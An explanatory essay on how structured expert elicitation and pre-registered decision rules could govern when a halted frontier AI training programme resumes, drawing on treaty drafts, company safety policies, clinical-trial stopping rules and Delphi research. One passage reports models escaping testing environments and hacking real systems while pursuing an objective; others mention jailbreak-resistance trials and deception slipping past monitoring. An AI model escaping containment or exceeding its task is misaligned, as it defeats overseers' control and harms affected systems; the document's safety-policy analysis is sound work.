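# Structured expert elicitation for deciding when to resume frontier AI training

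## Deciding when a halted AI programme may resume

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for obtaining probabilities from experts and combining them. Analysts use it when a decision cannot wait for the data that would settle it. Nuclear engineers have used it to estimate how often rare accidents happen, volcanologists to estimate the chance of another eruption, and climate scientists to estimate sea-level rise. If governments halt frontier AI training, meaning the training of the most capable general-purpose AI systems, someone must later judge whether it may resume. Governments have not yet faced this decision, but the procedure may suit it, since probably no single measurement will provide the answer.

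During 2026, discussion of a halt spread from policy papers to AI companies and the US Congress. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development, should that become necessary (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed the request. Two months later, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities now so that risk prevention can keep up. OpenAI has already paused its model training once on its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach involving the AI platform Hugging Face forced the pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

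A temporary halt needs a test for when it should end, and drafters tend to leave that test underspecified. One example is a US bill from September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence (roughly, AI that exceeds human cognitive ability) and temporarily pause the most advanced AI systems (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, the pause would last until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency, advised by a board of AI experts, would decide what those rules require of a model.

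### How current proposals would end a halt

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, has a similar gap. Its signatories include the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and five Nobel laureates. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would end only once the public strongly backs the work and a "broad scientific consensus" holds that developers will proceed "safely and controllably" (reproduced in Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

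A poll can measure public support. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans said superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. There is no comparable way to measure whether the scientific condition has been met. The sentence does not specify whose consensus counts, how broad it must be, or how much remaining risk the word "safely" allows, so two honest observers could survey the field in 2030 and disagree about whether the condition holds. Perhaps a single sentence cannot be expected to settle these questions, but the longer proposals are not much more precise.

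*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations, the single steps of arithmetic a chip performs). The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

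The authors intend these limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, potentially for decades. As possible signs that the time has come, Scher and colleagues list:

- a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) with a years-long record of solving its problems;
- an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
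- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a globally monitored development project that proceeds with caution.

They add that the exact details "remain open to debate". The draft's articles on revision and duration set out a procedure rather than a test. The agreement has no end date. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend it by consensus, and a technical body can propose new thresholds, which either country can veto. The two countries can therefore loosen the limits whenever they both want to, for any reason.

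Companies' safety policies are structured similarly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades those policies, quotes Meta's promise to stop development if a model reaches a critical level of risk that the company cannot mitigate. Meta also promises to pause while it investigates whether other barriers to a catastrophe remain. The quoted wording does not specify what the investigation must find before work resumes.

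### What an expert council would have to answer

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined how agreements on nuclear weapons, missile defence, warships, biological weapons, greenhouse gases and the ozone layer handle exit. He found that none of them sets specific criteria that, once met, would end the treaty entirely. They mainly regulate withdrawal by a state that wants to leave before the goal is met. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, for instance, let a party withdraw if "extraordinary events" jeopardised its supreme interests, and the United States did so in 2002.

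The finding is less damning than it may sound. The negotiators of a ban on biological weapons did not expect those weapons to become safe, so they had little reason to write a test for ending the ban. Most proposals to limit AI, however, envisage an end. Finke expects a series of gradual increases in the limit on training computation, and calls a condition for raising it a "relaxation condition". Resuming could then mean several smaller decisions, each of which needs its own justification.

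One of his candidates is a council of AI safety experts whose approval the states require before they relax the limit. Somebody must still decide what to ask it. The states might ask for the likelihood of catastrophic harm, say human extinction, over the next 25 years, once with the agreement in force and once without it. (Finke's text would have the states terminate the agreement if the likelihood is substantially lower with the agreement in place. That must be a slip, since it would end the agreement just when it was doing the most good. The sensible rule runs the other way, and a reader can catch the error only because the rule is on paper.)

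Finke gives two reasons why states might reject the council's verdict. A government and the council may weigh the sources of risk differently, one worrying more about mass unemployment and the other about AI systems beyond human control. The governments together may also assess the risk more or less conservatively than the council does. Either way, they would see the council as a limit on their sovereignty and would be less likely to sign in the first place.

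How much a better procedure could help depends on what the parties disagree about. If they care about different harms, the council can report a separate probability for each harm and let the parties weigh them. If they differ over how much risk is tolerable, they can set the tolerable level themselves before the council answers. Both approaches separate the readiness determination, a panel's formal finding on whether the safety conditions for resuming are met, from the resumption judgment, the governments' decision to restart. But if a government's own probability estimate differs from the council's, this separation doesn't help, and the government would need some reason to trust the council's estimate over its own.

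Finke also considers giving the council narrower questions, similar to a list of unsolved problems in mathematics. The states could require mathematical proof that a system meets its safety requirements, or a complete account of the internal features that produce its outputs. They could also require a capable system that resists determined attempts to draw harmful output from it. Finke describes a trial of this last condition in which testers spent about 3,000 hours on one system, and none obtained harmful output on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several testers succeeded on all ten within five days. Narrower questions are easier to settle, but the answers can still depend heavily on who does the testing. Finke does not regard any of these conditions as sufficient alone.

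Finke recommends setting the conditions for relaxing the limits later. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social disruption. The parties themselves would have to accept the conditions, because Finke expects some states to fear AI more than others and wants to prevent terms that are too lax or too strict. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A state could withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states mainly to research and left the binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose limits from the start.

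If nobody can agree, the restrictions stay in place under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but under Finke's proposal they seem to lapse after five years unless the parties extend them. Finke's proposal might therefore allow a halt to end even if a council reports that it cannot tell, whereas the Scher draft would prolong it.

### Rules and judgment

One article of the draft treaty contains both a numerical rule and an open-ended judgment. If a company reports a training run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, it has broken the limit of 10²⁴, and every inspector who can read the logs will agree. If monitors notice worrying behaviour in a permitted run of 5 × 10²² FLOP, the technical body can order a pause until it "deems it safe" to continue. Two competent teams could study the same logs and decide differently, and an outsider could not show which was mistaken, because the article gives no procedure for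 making the decision.

A procedure is more rule-like, as the term is used here, the more consistently it gives the same verdict for the same inputs and the more fully other people can check the steps in between. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps for this reason, noting that treaties commonly use them to avoid disputes over what qualitative language means.

The drawback is that a numerical threshold may measure the wrong thing. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous capabilities. They also cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce capabilities that had previously required 27 times as much computation. The cap could still be applied consistently, but the systems it permits would become steadily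 more capable. The draft responds by restricting research and providing a power to revise the thresholds, but using that power again requires judgment.

Finke finds the same tension among exit conditions. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability but low on accuracy, meaning whether a condition captures the true level of risk. He rates progress in safety and preparedness high on accuracy but only medium on verifiability. If he had to choose, he would put accuracy first. An older paper, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), proposes a scheme that leans towards the rule. AI developers would pause when a model fails a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after reaching certain safety thresholds. Somebody would still have to choose those evaluations and thresholds and defend them as a measure of safety.

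In structured expert elicitation, the analyst fixes the questions, the scoring and the method of combining answers beforehand, so the same recorded answers always lead to the same result. The experts still use judgment, and nobody can audit how they reach their answers. A second panel might well answer differently, but an outsider could at least see which questions the two panels disagreed on.

### Probabilities and how to check them

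Experts in an elicitation give subjective probabilities, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that express how strongly they believe something will happen. Comparing bets gives these numbers a precise meaning. An expert who answers 0.2 should be indifferent between winning a prize if the event occurs and winning the same prize for drawing a red ball from an urn with 20 red balls out of 100.

AI researchers already state probabilities of catastrophe in public. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, gives about a 50% chance that everyone dies because of the development of smarter-than-human AI. Bengio in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. These estimates are for slightly different events, a common problem when people give numbers without first agreeing on a question. No outcome could prove either estimate wrong, since both allow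 for catastrophe and for its absence.

An expert's calibration can be checked over a long series of answers. An expert is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about one in five of the events given a 20% probability should happen. For quantities such as a date or a cost, experts usually state quantiles, which are values that the quantity falls below with a stated probability. If an expert gives the 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the true value should fall between the lowest and highest nine times in ten.

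An expert asked to predict how many days would pass before several testers succeeded on all ten cases in the public challenge that Finke describes might have answered 10, 40 and 200 days for the three quantiles. The true figure was at most five days, which is below that range. One miss proves little, because even a perfectly calibrated expert misses one time in ten. Four or more misses in ten unrelated questions would be strong evidence of overconfidence, meaning that the expert's ranges are too narrow for what they know. A calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 80 sets of ten questions. The opposite fault is to give ranges so wide, such as one day to a century, that they rarely miss but are rarely useful.

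Elicitation therefore uses two kinds of question. The target question is the one that must be answered to make the decision, such as the probability of a catastrophe if states raise the training limit tenfold, and nobody yet knows the answer. A seed question comes from the same field, but the analyst knows the answer or soon will, and uses it to score the experts. The number of days in the public challenge could be a seed question if the experts had not already read the result. The method assumes that experts who do well on seed questions will also do well on the target question, which is a large assumption when the target is an event without precedent.

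Elicitations usually follow the same steps. The analyst first gathers the background evidence and writes questions precise enough that two experts cannot read them differently. The analyst then chooses the experts and has them practise stating probabilities, since people who know a subject well may never have had to give a 5% quantile. The experts answer separately and write down their reasons. In the Delphi method, they then see the group's anonymous answers and revise their own over several rounds. In mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, the analyst scores the experts on seed questions and weights them by their scores. The analyst combines the answers into one probability or one distribution and compares the result with the decision-makers' threshold. The questions, individual answers, reasons and weights are kept in an audit trail so that an outsider can rework the calculation.

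## Fixing the question and the decision rule in advance

Suppose 20 experts estimate the probability that raising a training limit will lead to a catastrophe, and governments have agreed to tolerate a 1% risk. Fifteen experts answer 0.5% and five answer 20%. If the rule is that three-quarters of the panel must put the risk below 1%, training can resume. If the rule is that the panel's average must be below 1%, training cannot resume, because the average is about 5.4%. Either rule is defensible, but anyone who chooses between them after reading the answers is also deciding whether training resumes.

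A pre-registered criterion prevents this. It is a question, threshold or decision rule that the organisers write down before the experts answer. Medicine has a similar safeguard: since 2005, leading journals have required researchers to register a trial's main outcome before they enrol patients, so that they cannot later switch to whichever outcome looks best. For a readiness determination, the organisers can fix:

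- the event, the time horizon and the conditions that the experts should assume;
- the evidence that the panel sees, with a cut-off date and a note of anything withheld;
- the rule for combining the answers, such as an equal or a weighted average;
- the threshold for the combined figure;
- what counts as consensus, if the rule requires it, and what happens if the panel doesn't reach it;
- who may depart from the rule, and where they must record their reasons.

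### A question that a clairvoyant could answer

The event is usually the hardest item to write. Decision analysts check their wording with the clairvoyance test, associated with Ronald Howard of Stanford. A question passes if someone who knew every fact about the future, but couldn't read the question-writer's mind, could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will the US National Hurricane Center record a hurricane landfall in Florida in 2030?" passes, while "Will 2030 be a bad year for hurricanes?" fails.

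A clairvoyant could not answer "Is alignment solved?" without first asking which AI systems the question covers, whose intentions they should follow, how often they may fail, and whether a method counts if it works only on today's models.

Asking about a harm is better, but "Will an AI system trained after the limit rises cause a catastrophe?" still leaves the clairvoyant wondering what a catastrophe is, by when it must happen and who decides that AI caused it. A version that comes close to passing might be (the figures are only illustrative):

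> Suppose governments raise the limit on training runs from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP on 1 January 2031, whatever this panel reports, and keep all other restrictions in force. What is the probability that, before 1 January 2036, an AI system trained above the old limit takes actions that its operators did not authorise and that kill at least 10,000 people, according to a majority of a named board of inquiry?

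The board decides whether the event happened, but a bad enough catastrophe might leave no board to convene, so the organisers should add that the event then counts as having happened. The question also needs the words "whatever this panel reports", because an expert might otherwise assume that governments would raise the limit only after safety research had gone well, and so give a lower estimate. The panel would then be reassuring governments partly on the assumption that somebody else had checked. Like the council in Finke's proposal, the panel should also estimate the risk if the limit stays, because existing systems or secret projects could cause the same kind of harm.

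Because this question is precise, it leaves out deliberate misuse by people, a gradual loss of political control, and a system that hides its aims until 2037. The organisers can write more questions to cover these, but the set will probably never capture everything people mean by "alignment". The vague question only seems to cover more, since each expert interprets it differently.

"Is it safe enough to resume?" fails the test for another reason. The answer depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, so the clairvoyant couldn't answer even after foreseeing every death that would follow.

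### What counts as consensus

A panel's consensus describes only how closely the panellists agree, and the analyst decides how close is close enough. In health research, where the Delphi method is common, analysts have often not settled this in advance. *Defining consensus* (Diamond, Grant and colleagues, 2014) reviewed a random sample of 100 Delphi studies published between 2000 and 2009. Researchers set out to assess consensus in 98 of them, but defined it in only 72 and did so beforehand in only 64. The most common definition was percentage agreement, with a median threshold of 75%. Researchers concluded that they had reached consensus in 86 studies, but had specified a threshold value in advance in only 42 of those.

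*How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* (Schifano and Niederberger, 2025), a later review of 287 studies from 2018 to 2021, found no sign of improvement. Researchers had defined consensus beforehand in 36% of the studies and afterwards in 3%. In the other 61%, the timing was unclear or unreported. The two reviews may have coded unclear cases differently, so practice may not have got worse. But the newer figures probably make practice look better than it is, since the reviewers excluded studies that gave no clear criterion.

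The cut-offs in those 287 studies ranged from 40% to 100% agreement, and even a fixed percentage can leave open which ratings count as agreement. Schifano and Niederberger describe an experiment that compared rating scales with three, five and nine points, all with a 75% cut-off. The five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. The researchers had counted a different number of points as agreement on each scale.

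Under the CREDES reporting checklist, reproduced in *Youth-developed recommendations on public health planning for future pandemics*, researchers should decide beforehand what counts as consensus, when the rounds end and what to do if the panel does not agree. The last matters most for a halt, which might continue or lapse by default if no one has planned for disagreement. ACCORD covers all consensus methods, but it is a guide to what researchers should report and sets no rules for how they run the exercise. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024) explain it item by item in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*.

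A third standard, DELPHISTAR, was itself developed through a Delphi study, *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*. Its developers kept an item only if at least 75% of respondents rated it 6 or 7 on a seven-point scale, which fully defines agreement. *Delphi Consensus in Otolaryngology* (2025) checked 86 ear, nose and throat studies against DELPHISTAR and rated only three as good for completeness. Most of the studies included a consensus criterion, but many omitted the rule for stopping. DELPHISTAR appeared in August 2024, so many of these studies probably predate it, and the result is weak evidence about whether such checklists work.

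### Stopping boundaries in clinical trials

Clinical trials show how a fixed rule and expert discretion can work together. While a large trial is running, an independent committee reviews the accumulating results and advises whether to stop. The committee typically compares the treated and untreated patients using z, the difference between the groups divided by its standard error. If a drug does nothing, z will be beyond 1.96 in either direction in about 5% of trials. If the committee looks twice, halfway through and at the end, and stops whenever z passes 1.96 in either direction, it will wrongly conclude that a useless drug has an effect in about 8% of trials, because the second look adds another chance of a false positive.

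In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming proposed a boundary that starts high and comes down. At look k out of K equally spaced looks, the committee stops if z exceeds

z_k = C × √(K/k),

where C is a constant chosen to keep the overall error rate at 5%. For two looks, C is about 1.98. The boundary is therefore 1.98 × √2, or about 2.80, at the halfway point and 1.98 at the end. A useless drug has about a 0.5% chance of crossing the first boundary, which leaves about 4.5% for the second. If z is 2.3 halfway through, the drug would pass an ordinary significance test, but the committee carries on.

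Committees treat these boundaries as strong guidance but may depart from them. A well-known example is the Women's Health Initiative, a US programme that included a trial of oestrogen in 10,739 women who had had a hysterectomy. In February 2004 the trial's sponsor, the National Institutes of Health, decided to end treatment about a year early, although the results had not crossed any stopping boundary and the monitoring board was divided. The sponsor's reasons were that oestrogen increased the risk of stroke and, after nearly seven years, was unlikely to show the hoped-for protection against heart disease. Because the boundaries were on record, other researchers could see that the sponsor had departed from them and could dispute its reasons.

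Some departures from the rule are riskier than others. A committee that stops a trial and declares success before the results cross the boundary for benefit increases the chance of endorsing a useless drug. Continuing after they cross it does not increase that chance, as long as the committee still applies the final test. An equivalent rule for a halt on AI training would let the panel withhold a readiness determination for recorded reasons even when the criteria are met, but never grant one when they are not. Such a rule could prolong a halt needlessly, but the panel's discretion could not cause a premature restart.

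The comparison with clinical trials is limited because nobody can calculate how often an expert panel would wrongly clear a dangerous AI system. Statisticians can calculate how often a useless drug will cross a boundary because they know the distribution of z when a drug has no effect.

### Missing triggers in AI companies' policies

AI developers have mostly not written criteria of this kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. For major steps such as pausing development, most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. The study graded documents, and a company might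 behave better or worse than its policy, but either way an outsider cannot predict when it would stop or restart.

Anthropic provided an example in November 2026. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, of its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly meant to secure the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft and to improve its alignment. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), which describes a delay to the model's release rather than its pretraining, quotes Amodei as saying the company could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". His statement gives an approximate date for deciding whether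 to resume, but no test for the decision. A clairvoyant couldn't say whether the condition had been met without first asking who "we" are and what progress would satisfy them.

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is much more precise, yet informed readers disagreed about whether the company had reached it. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), one way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" two years of progress at its baseline rate within one year. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the speed-up, and further acceleration must seem likely if the trend continues.

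In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, an independent evaluator with access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. A day later, Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) concluded from METR's newer data that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future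 models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

Including expectations makes sense because the research behind faster progress has already happened by the time a benchmark shows it, so a company that waits for the benchmark will act late. But Anthropic's wording doesn't attach a number to "expect", so it is unclear whether a company that gives a doubling a 40% chance expects it. Zinner points out that the filing does not identify the future models, the size of the acceleration or its date. Outsiders also lack much of the evidence. METR's evaluators disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of what they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

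A forecast would be easier to audit. The policy could count the threshold as met when a panel's combined probability of a doubling over the next twelve months exceeds 50%. A year later, anyone with the data could compare the forecast with what happened. They would still have to agree on the baseline, which is hard because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

### When the criteria turn out to be wrong

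Whoever writes the criteria in 2027 cannot know what experts will worry about in 2032. SaferAI's researchers found that company policies tend to focus on known risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and that most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown ones. In the summer of 2026, it emerged that models from several companies had escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into real systems while pursuing an objective, as CyberScoop reported. If a panel's criteria had covered only human misuse, it might have had to clear a model that had done this.

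Defenders of pre-registration can reply that organisers may amend the criteria if they date and justify each change. Anthropic keeps such a record for its safety goals in *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, which includes the 19 February 2026 wording of one goal. By 1 January 2027, the company would develop an internal method for getting past its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons that at least matched all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic marked the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. Because the original wording is still public, outsiders can ask whether the comparison also covered chemical weapons and challenge Anthropic's assessment of its own success.

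SaferAI's researchers found other revisions that weakened companies' commitments without a clear justification. They argue that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a reasonable adaptation from a retreat.

Even if amendments are dated, governments under pressure to restart could always find some reason to loosen the criterion. Adopting an amendment before anyone opens the experts' answers offers some protection, because nobody can tailor it to those answers. If governments adopt it afterwards, the panel can report its finding under both the old and the new criteria.

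Trial statisticians found a way to allow some changes without losing control of the total error. Under a method that Gordon Lan and David DeMets published in 1983, a committee decides in advance how it will use up its 5% allowance for error as data accumulate. It can then look at the data at times nobody had planned. Governments could treat risk similarly, by allowing new questions at any time while keeping the total tolerated risk fixed. If they accept 1% in all and a newly discovered danger accounts for 0.4%, only 0.6% remains for everything else. (Adding the risks up like this is slightly cautious, since two of the harms might happen together.)

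### Estimating the risk and deciding how much to accept

Experts cannot derive that 1% threshold from their technical knowledge. Two experts may both put the probability of a catastrophe at 2% and still disagree about resuming, because one would accept 5% for faster medical research and the other would not accept 0.1%. If the organisers ask only for the probability, the experts answer only the question they know something about. Governments should decide how much danger to impose on everyone else, just as officials near a volcano decide whether evacuated residents may return.

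Governments would need to choose a number for the risk they will accept. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices cannot reduce the risks of AI to zero but can make them "very small". A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all of the roughly 8 billion people alive means 8 million expected deaths, though it may sound very small.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), the 166 experts surveyed generally agreed that neither AI companies nor governments should set thresholds by themselves. They also saw a danger that companies would underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Most of the people invited belonged to an OECD network that advises on AI policy, so the sample may favour consultation more than AI researchers at large do. The survey covered several kinds of threshold, including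 ones based on a model's capabilities, where technical advice matters more. Governments could consult widely on the tolerable probability of a given harm and still take responsibility for the final figure.

According to CyberScoop, Amodei has suggested that new legislation could empower a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to determine when a pause is warranted. If the same body also decided when to resume, it would need to publish its risk estimate and its risk tolerance separately. Otherwise, outsiders could not tell whether it allowed training to resume because the estimated risk had fallen or because officials had become willing to accept more risk.

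Even if governments fix their figure beforehand, they might have reason to keep it from the panel. An expert who wants training to resume and knows the limit is 1% may be tempted to answer 0.9%. Governments could leave the figure with a third party and reveal it with the experts' answers, but the public could not then object to it beforehand.

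## The Delphi method: repeated anonymous estimates with feedback

In 1951, the RAND Corporation, a think tank working mainly for the US Air Force, asked seven experts how many Hiroshima-sized atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the US arms industry. Four were economists, and the others were a systems analyst, an electronics engineer and a specialist in physical vulnerability. They answered five questionnaires, about a week apart, and between rounds they saw information from each other's replies. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs and their final ones from 167 to 360, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*. The study stayed secret for about a decade. Its organisers then publicly described the method as a way to get the most reliable consensus from a group of experts (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963, *An Experimental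 Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*).

The highest estimate was at first 100 times the lowest, and by the end only about twice the lowest. Nobody knows whether the experts had moved closer to the truth, because the attack never happened. A panel on AI risk could narrow its range in the same way, and governments still wouldn't know whether its estimates had become more accurate. To find out whether convergence improves accuracy, researchers had to test the method on questions with known answers.

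### The procedure

Helmer and Norman Dalkey wanted an alternative to the committee. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, listed three problems with committees: the member who talks most tends to sway the rest, whether or not they know the subject; much of the talk is irrelevant or repetitive; and members feel pressure to compromise. A typical Delphi exercise tries to reduce these problems as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone, and the others never learn who gave which answer. This anonymity limits the influence of dominant people.
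2. The organiser sends everyone the median (the middle answer) and the interquartile range (the range of the middle half of the answers). Because all communication goes through the organiser, this controlled feedback cuts out irrelevant talk.
3. The experts answer again. Anyone far from the median must give reasons, which the organiser summarises for the others to rebut. Repeating the question gives people a chance to correct a hasty first answer or use information they had overlooked.
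4. After the last round, the organiser takes the median as the group's answer. Nobody has to agree with it, and dissenting answers still count, so there is less pressure to conform.

In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) described a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. In *Experiments in Group Prediction*, Dalkey (1968) found that most of the convergence in estimates comes between the first and second rounds.

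Suppose seven experts estimate the probability that raising a training limit will lead to a catastrophe, and governments have agreed to proceed if the average is below 1%.

| Expert | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| B | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| C | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| D | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| E | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| F | 2% | 1% |
| G | 6% | 2% |
| **Median** | **0.5%** | **0.5%** |
| **Average** | **1.43%** | **0.73%** |

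After round 1, the organiser reports a median of 0.5% and an interquartile range of 0.2% to 2%. Experts A and G gave estimates outside that range, so they must explain their reasoning. A writes that the new systems will differ little from existing ones. G writes that current monitoring misses some kinds of deception. In round 2, five of the seven experts move their estimates towards the middle.

The median stays the same because no estimate has crossed it. If G's argument had persuaded C to move from 0.4% to 0.9%, the median would have risen to 0.7%. But the average has fallen by half, so training may now resume. That is reassuring if F and G lowered their estimates because A had a good argument, but if they just disliked being the odd ones out, the danger is no smaller than in round 1. A rule based on the median would be less sensitive to this kind of conformity, but it would also give the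 same result if G had answered 60%.

### Tests on questions with known answers

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, tested the procedure on university students, mostly from UCLA. They answered questions whose answers they could estimate but did not know, such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965. Between rounds, they saw the group's median and quartiles. Over 220 questions, the median became more accurate on 89, became less accurate on 51 and stayed the same on 80, so it improved 64% of the time when it changed. In all eleven groups, it improved at least as often as it got worse. But the gain in accuracy was small compared with how far the answers converged.

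Dalkey's analysis suggests why the median tended to improve. Students who kept their first answer had usually been closer to the truth than those who changed, and they tended to be near the median already. So when the others moved towards the middle, they usually pulled the group's average in the right direction. Students also moved more when their first answer was further from the truth, as if they had some knowledge they hadn't used in the first round, but their distance from the median had a much stronger effect on how far they moved.

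The narrowing also made agreement a less reliable sign of accuracy. In the first round, the average error was roughly proportional to the spread of the answers, so a wide spread was a useful warning. After feedback, answers with the same spread had larger errors on average. A panel on AI training should therefore publish its first-round answers, since its final ones will probably make it look better informed than it is.

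The evidence that Delphi beats discussion is weaker. In one of Dalkey's experiments, two groups of five answered ten questions by questionnaire and ten by discussion. The questionnaire was more accurate on 13 questions and discussion on seven. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in four. Dalkey also cites a doctoral study by Robert Campbell, in which Delphi groups forecast 13 of 16 economic indicators more accurately than groups that could talk freely, and two less accurately.

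These discussion groups may have been a weak comparison for Delphi. In *Delphi Assessment* (1974), Sackman objected that Dalkey had picked discussion leaders at random, and that Campbell's groups had no leader and a fixed timetable. He also cited a 1970 study in which face-to-face groups did substantially better than Delphi groups on a complex software-estimation task.

It is unclear how much the feedback contributes. In an early RAND exercise that Dalkey described in 1967, 23 people saw feedback while a control group of 11 answered the same questions again without it. The control group converged about as much on most questions and was equally accurate. Dalkey's later experiments suggested that feedback does help. When one group reconsidered 20 questions after half an hour without feedback, its median improved on four and worsened on seven. After the group saw feedback, its median improved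 on nine and worsened on five. All of these numbers are small, and the two sets of results are hard to reconcile.

Dalkey found no benefit from showing people each other's reasons. This may be weak evidence about expert panels, since a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa rarely has useful reasons to share. Dalkey noted that his participants had exchanged only opinions and that exchanging hard information might have a different effect.

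Later reviewers disagreed about Delphi's accuracy. In 1991, Fred Woudenberg found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other ways of using judgment, and attributed its consensus mainly to pressure to conform. Gene Rowe and George Wright were more favourable in 1999. In their count, Delphi groups beat simple averages of independent answers in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures. These counts don't show how large the gains were, and many of the experiments used students and general-knowledge questions. Delphi probably improves somewhat on a simple average, but it is hard to predict how much it would help specialists facing an unprecedented risk.

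### Sackman's critique and the replies

Harold Sackman wrote his critique of Delphi at RAND, where the method began. He examined about 150 studies, judged Delphi by the standards psychologists apply to questionnaires and experiments, and concluded that it was unreliable and unvalidated in principle and "probably in practice". He wanted governments and companies to stop using it until experiments had established its validity. He acknowledged that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong.

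Some of his complaints concern avoidable faults. He found many questions too vague, and the clairvoyance test would help to catch these. He also thought panellists gave snap answers to complex questions. When he served on one panel, he got through 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. The organisers of a panel on AI training could avoid snap answers by asking fewer questions and giving panellists time to study the evidence.

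His argument about consensus is harder to answer. He thought that telling experts the median was in effect telling them the "correct" answer. He compared the result to a 1930s experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, who put people in a dark room with a fixed point of light, which seems to drift because there is nothing nearby to compare it with. When people judged the movement by themselves, their estimates differed widely, but after a few sessions together they converged on a common figure. Their agreement was not evidence of accuracy, because the light had never moved.

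The comparison doesn't fully fit Dalkey's experiments, because the median there moved towards the truth more often than away from it. It may fit a panel on AI catastrophe better. Students estimating the number of telephones in Africa can use what they know about populations and wealth, but experts on an unprecedented event have much less to base their estimates on, so the group's median may influence them more.

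Sackman also suspected that holdouts sometimes gave way to spare everyone another round. Organisers can remove that incentive by fixing the number of rounds beforehand. Sackman warned that a director who chooses which comments to pass on can steer the panel. In 1971, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant reported a Delphi study of educational goals in which they falsely told participants that the group had rated one item highly, and participants then raised their own ratings of it. Publishing the feedback exactly as the experts saw it would at least let an auditor check for such steering.

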